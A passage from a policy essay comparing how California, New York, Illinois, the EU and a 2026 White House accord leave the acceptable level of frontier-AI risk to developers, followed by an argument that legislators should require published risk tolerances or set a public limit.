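| Must the developer decide what risk is acceptable? | Yes, for each risk and overall | No | No |
| Must it have thresholds? | Yes, measurable ones | It must describe them | It must describe them in detail |
| Must it add a safety margin? | Yes, of a size it chooses | No | No |
| Does the text set a maximum probability of harm? | No | No | No |
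| May it release a model whose risk is too high? | No, but it decides what is too high | Only if its own framework allows this | Only if its own framework allows this |

The last row matters because both states require a developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If the engineer's company writes that it will not release a model whose safeguards let through more than 1 attempt in 500, releasing such a model would break the law. The company can change the limit, though. New York gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so the public might not learn of a looser limit until after the company has released a model under it.

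Legislators in both states had passed stricter bills. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The original RAISE Act contained a similar ban, which the amendments removed. Neither bill specified a probability, but courts would have decided which risks were unreasonable, a judgment now left to developers.

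Illinois' SB 315 adds mandatory audits from 2028, which should make it harder for a company to falsely claim that it follows its framework. But requiring an audit doesn't set a maximum risk. If auditors compare a company only with its own framework, they could approve a company that follows a very lenient policy.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

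These measures could help with conflicted decision-makers and poorly informed directors. A committee would be well placed to adopt a risk appetite, and an auditor could check whether staff kept within it. But a company can have the controls, the auditor and the committee without anyone deciding how much risk is too much.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for new models until August 2026. It cannot enforce them for models that were already on the market until August 2027, as AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or recall a model. If it does so because it rejects the company's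 view of acceptable risk, it will in effect have set a limit, at least for that case. It does not appear to have done this by early December 2026.

In California, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues found it legally unclear what counts as a violation. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI has not yet produced a ruling that might settle this. Violations are also difficult to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions.

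New York may prove stricter, because its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, has broad powers to write further rules. But an executive order from Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both the New York and California laws could be challenged.

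### Should the law set the acceptable level of risk?

The best argument for leaving the level to developers is that a number would be hard to enforce. If a law set the maximum at 1 in 100,000 per year, the engineer's colleagues, whose estimates range from 1 in a million to 1 in 5,000, could not show whether their company complied. A regulator would know even less about the model. Legislators could also choose a poor proxy, such as a test score, and need years to correct it. Disclosure lets them compare several approaches before setting a limit. From 2028, New York's new AI office must publish a yearly report on incidents and recommend any changes to the law.

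However, a law that only requires developers to keep their promises gives them a reason to promise little. If the engineer's company publishes its limit of 1 attempt in 500 and a test shows that 1 in 400 gets through, it has broken its framework and may face a fine. A rival that promises only "robust" safeguards could let through 1 in 20 and argue that it has complied. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers already used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that this limits what regulators can verify. Companies can also keep their more ambitious commitments out of the legally binding document. Anthropic and OpenAI could do this because they have separate documents for legal requirements.

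A limit set by a public body would apply equally to all companies, however candid or vague they are about the risk they accept. Only a public body could divide an industry-wide maximum among competing developers. A public limit would also answer the objection that private directors have no right to choose this risk for everyone else.

Legislators could start by requiring each developer to publish its own risk tolerance, stated as a severity and a yearly probability, and the reasoning that connects it to the developer's thresholds. Developers would still choose the level, and their estimates would remain uncertain, but they could no longer comply just by calling a risk "acceptable". The EU might be able to do this without a new law by revising the Code, which the AI Office must review at least every two years, with the first review due by July 2027. Signatories could refuse to sign a stricter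 version, but they would then have to convince the AI Office by other means that they comply with the Act.

The main danger is that companies would choose high figures to avoid fines. But if one company published 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000, regulators would have a specific reason to question the first, and legislators would have a range from which to choose a common maximum. Like the American nuclear safety goals, a public goal for AI could also begin as a standard for judging whether developers' thresholds are strict enough, without directly binding anyone.
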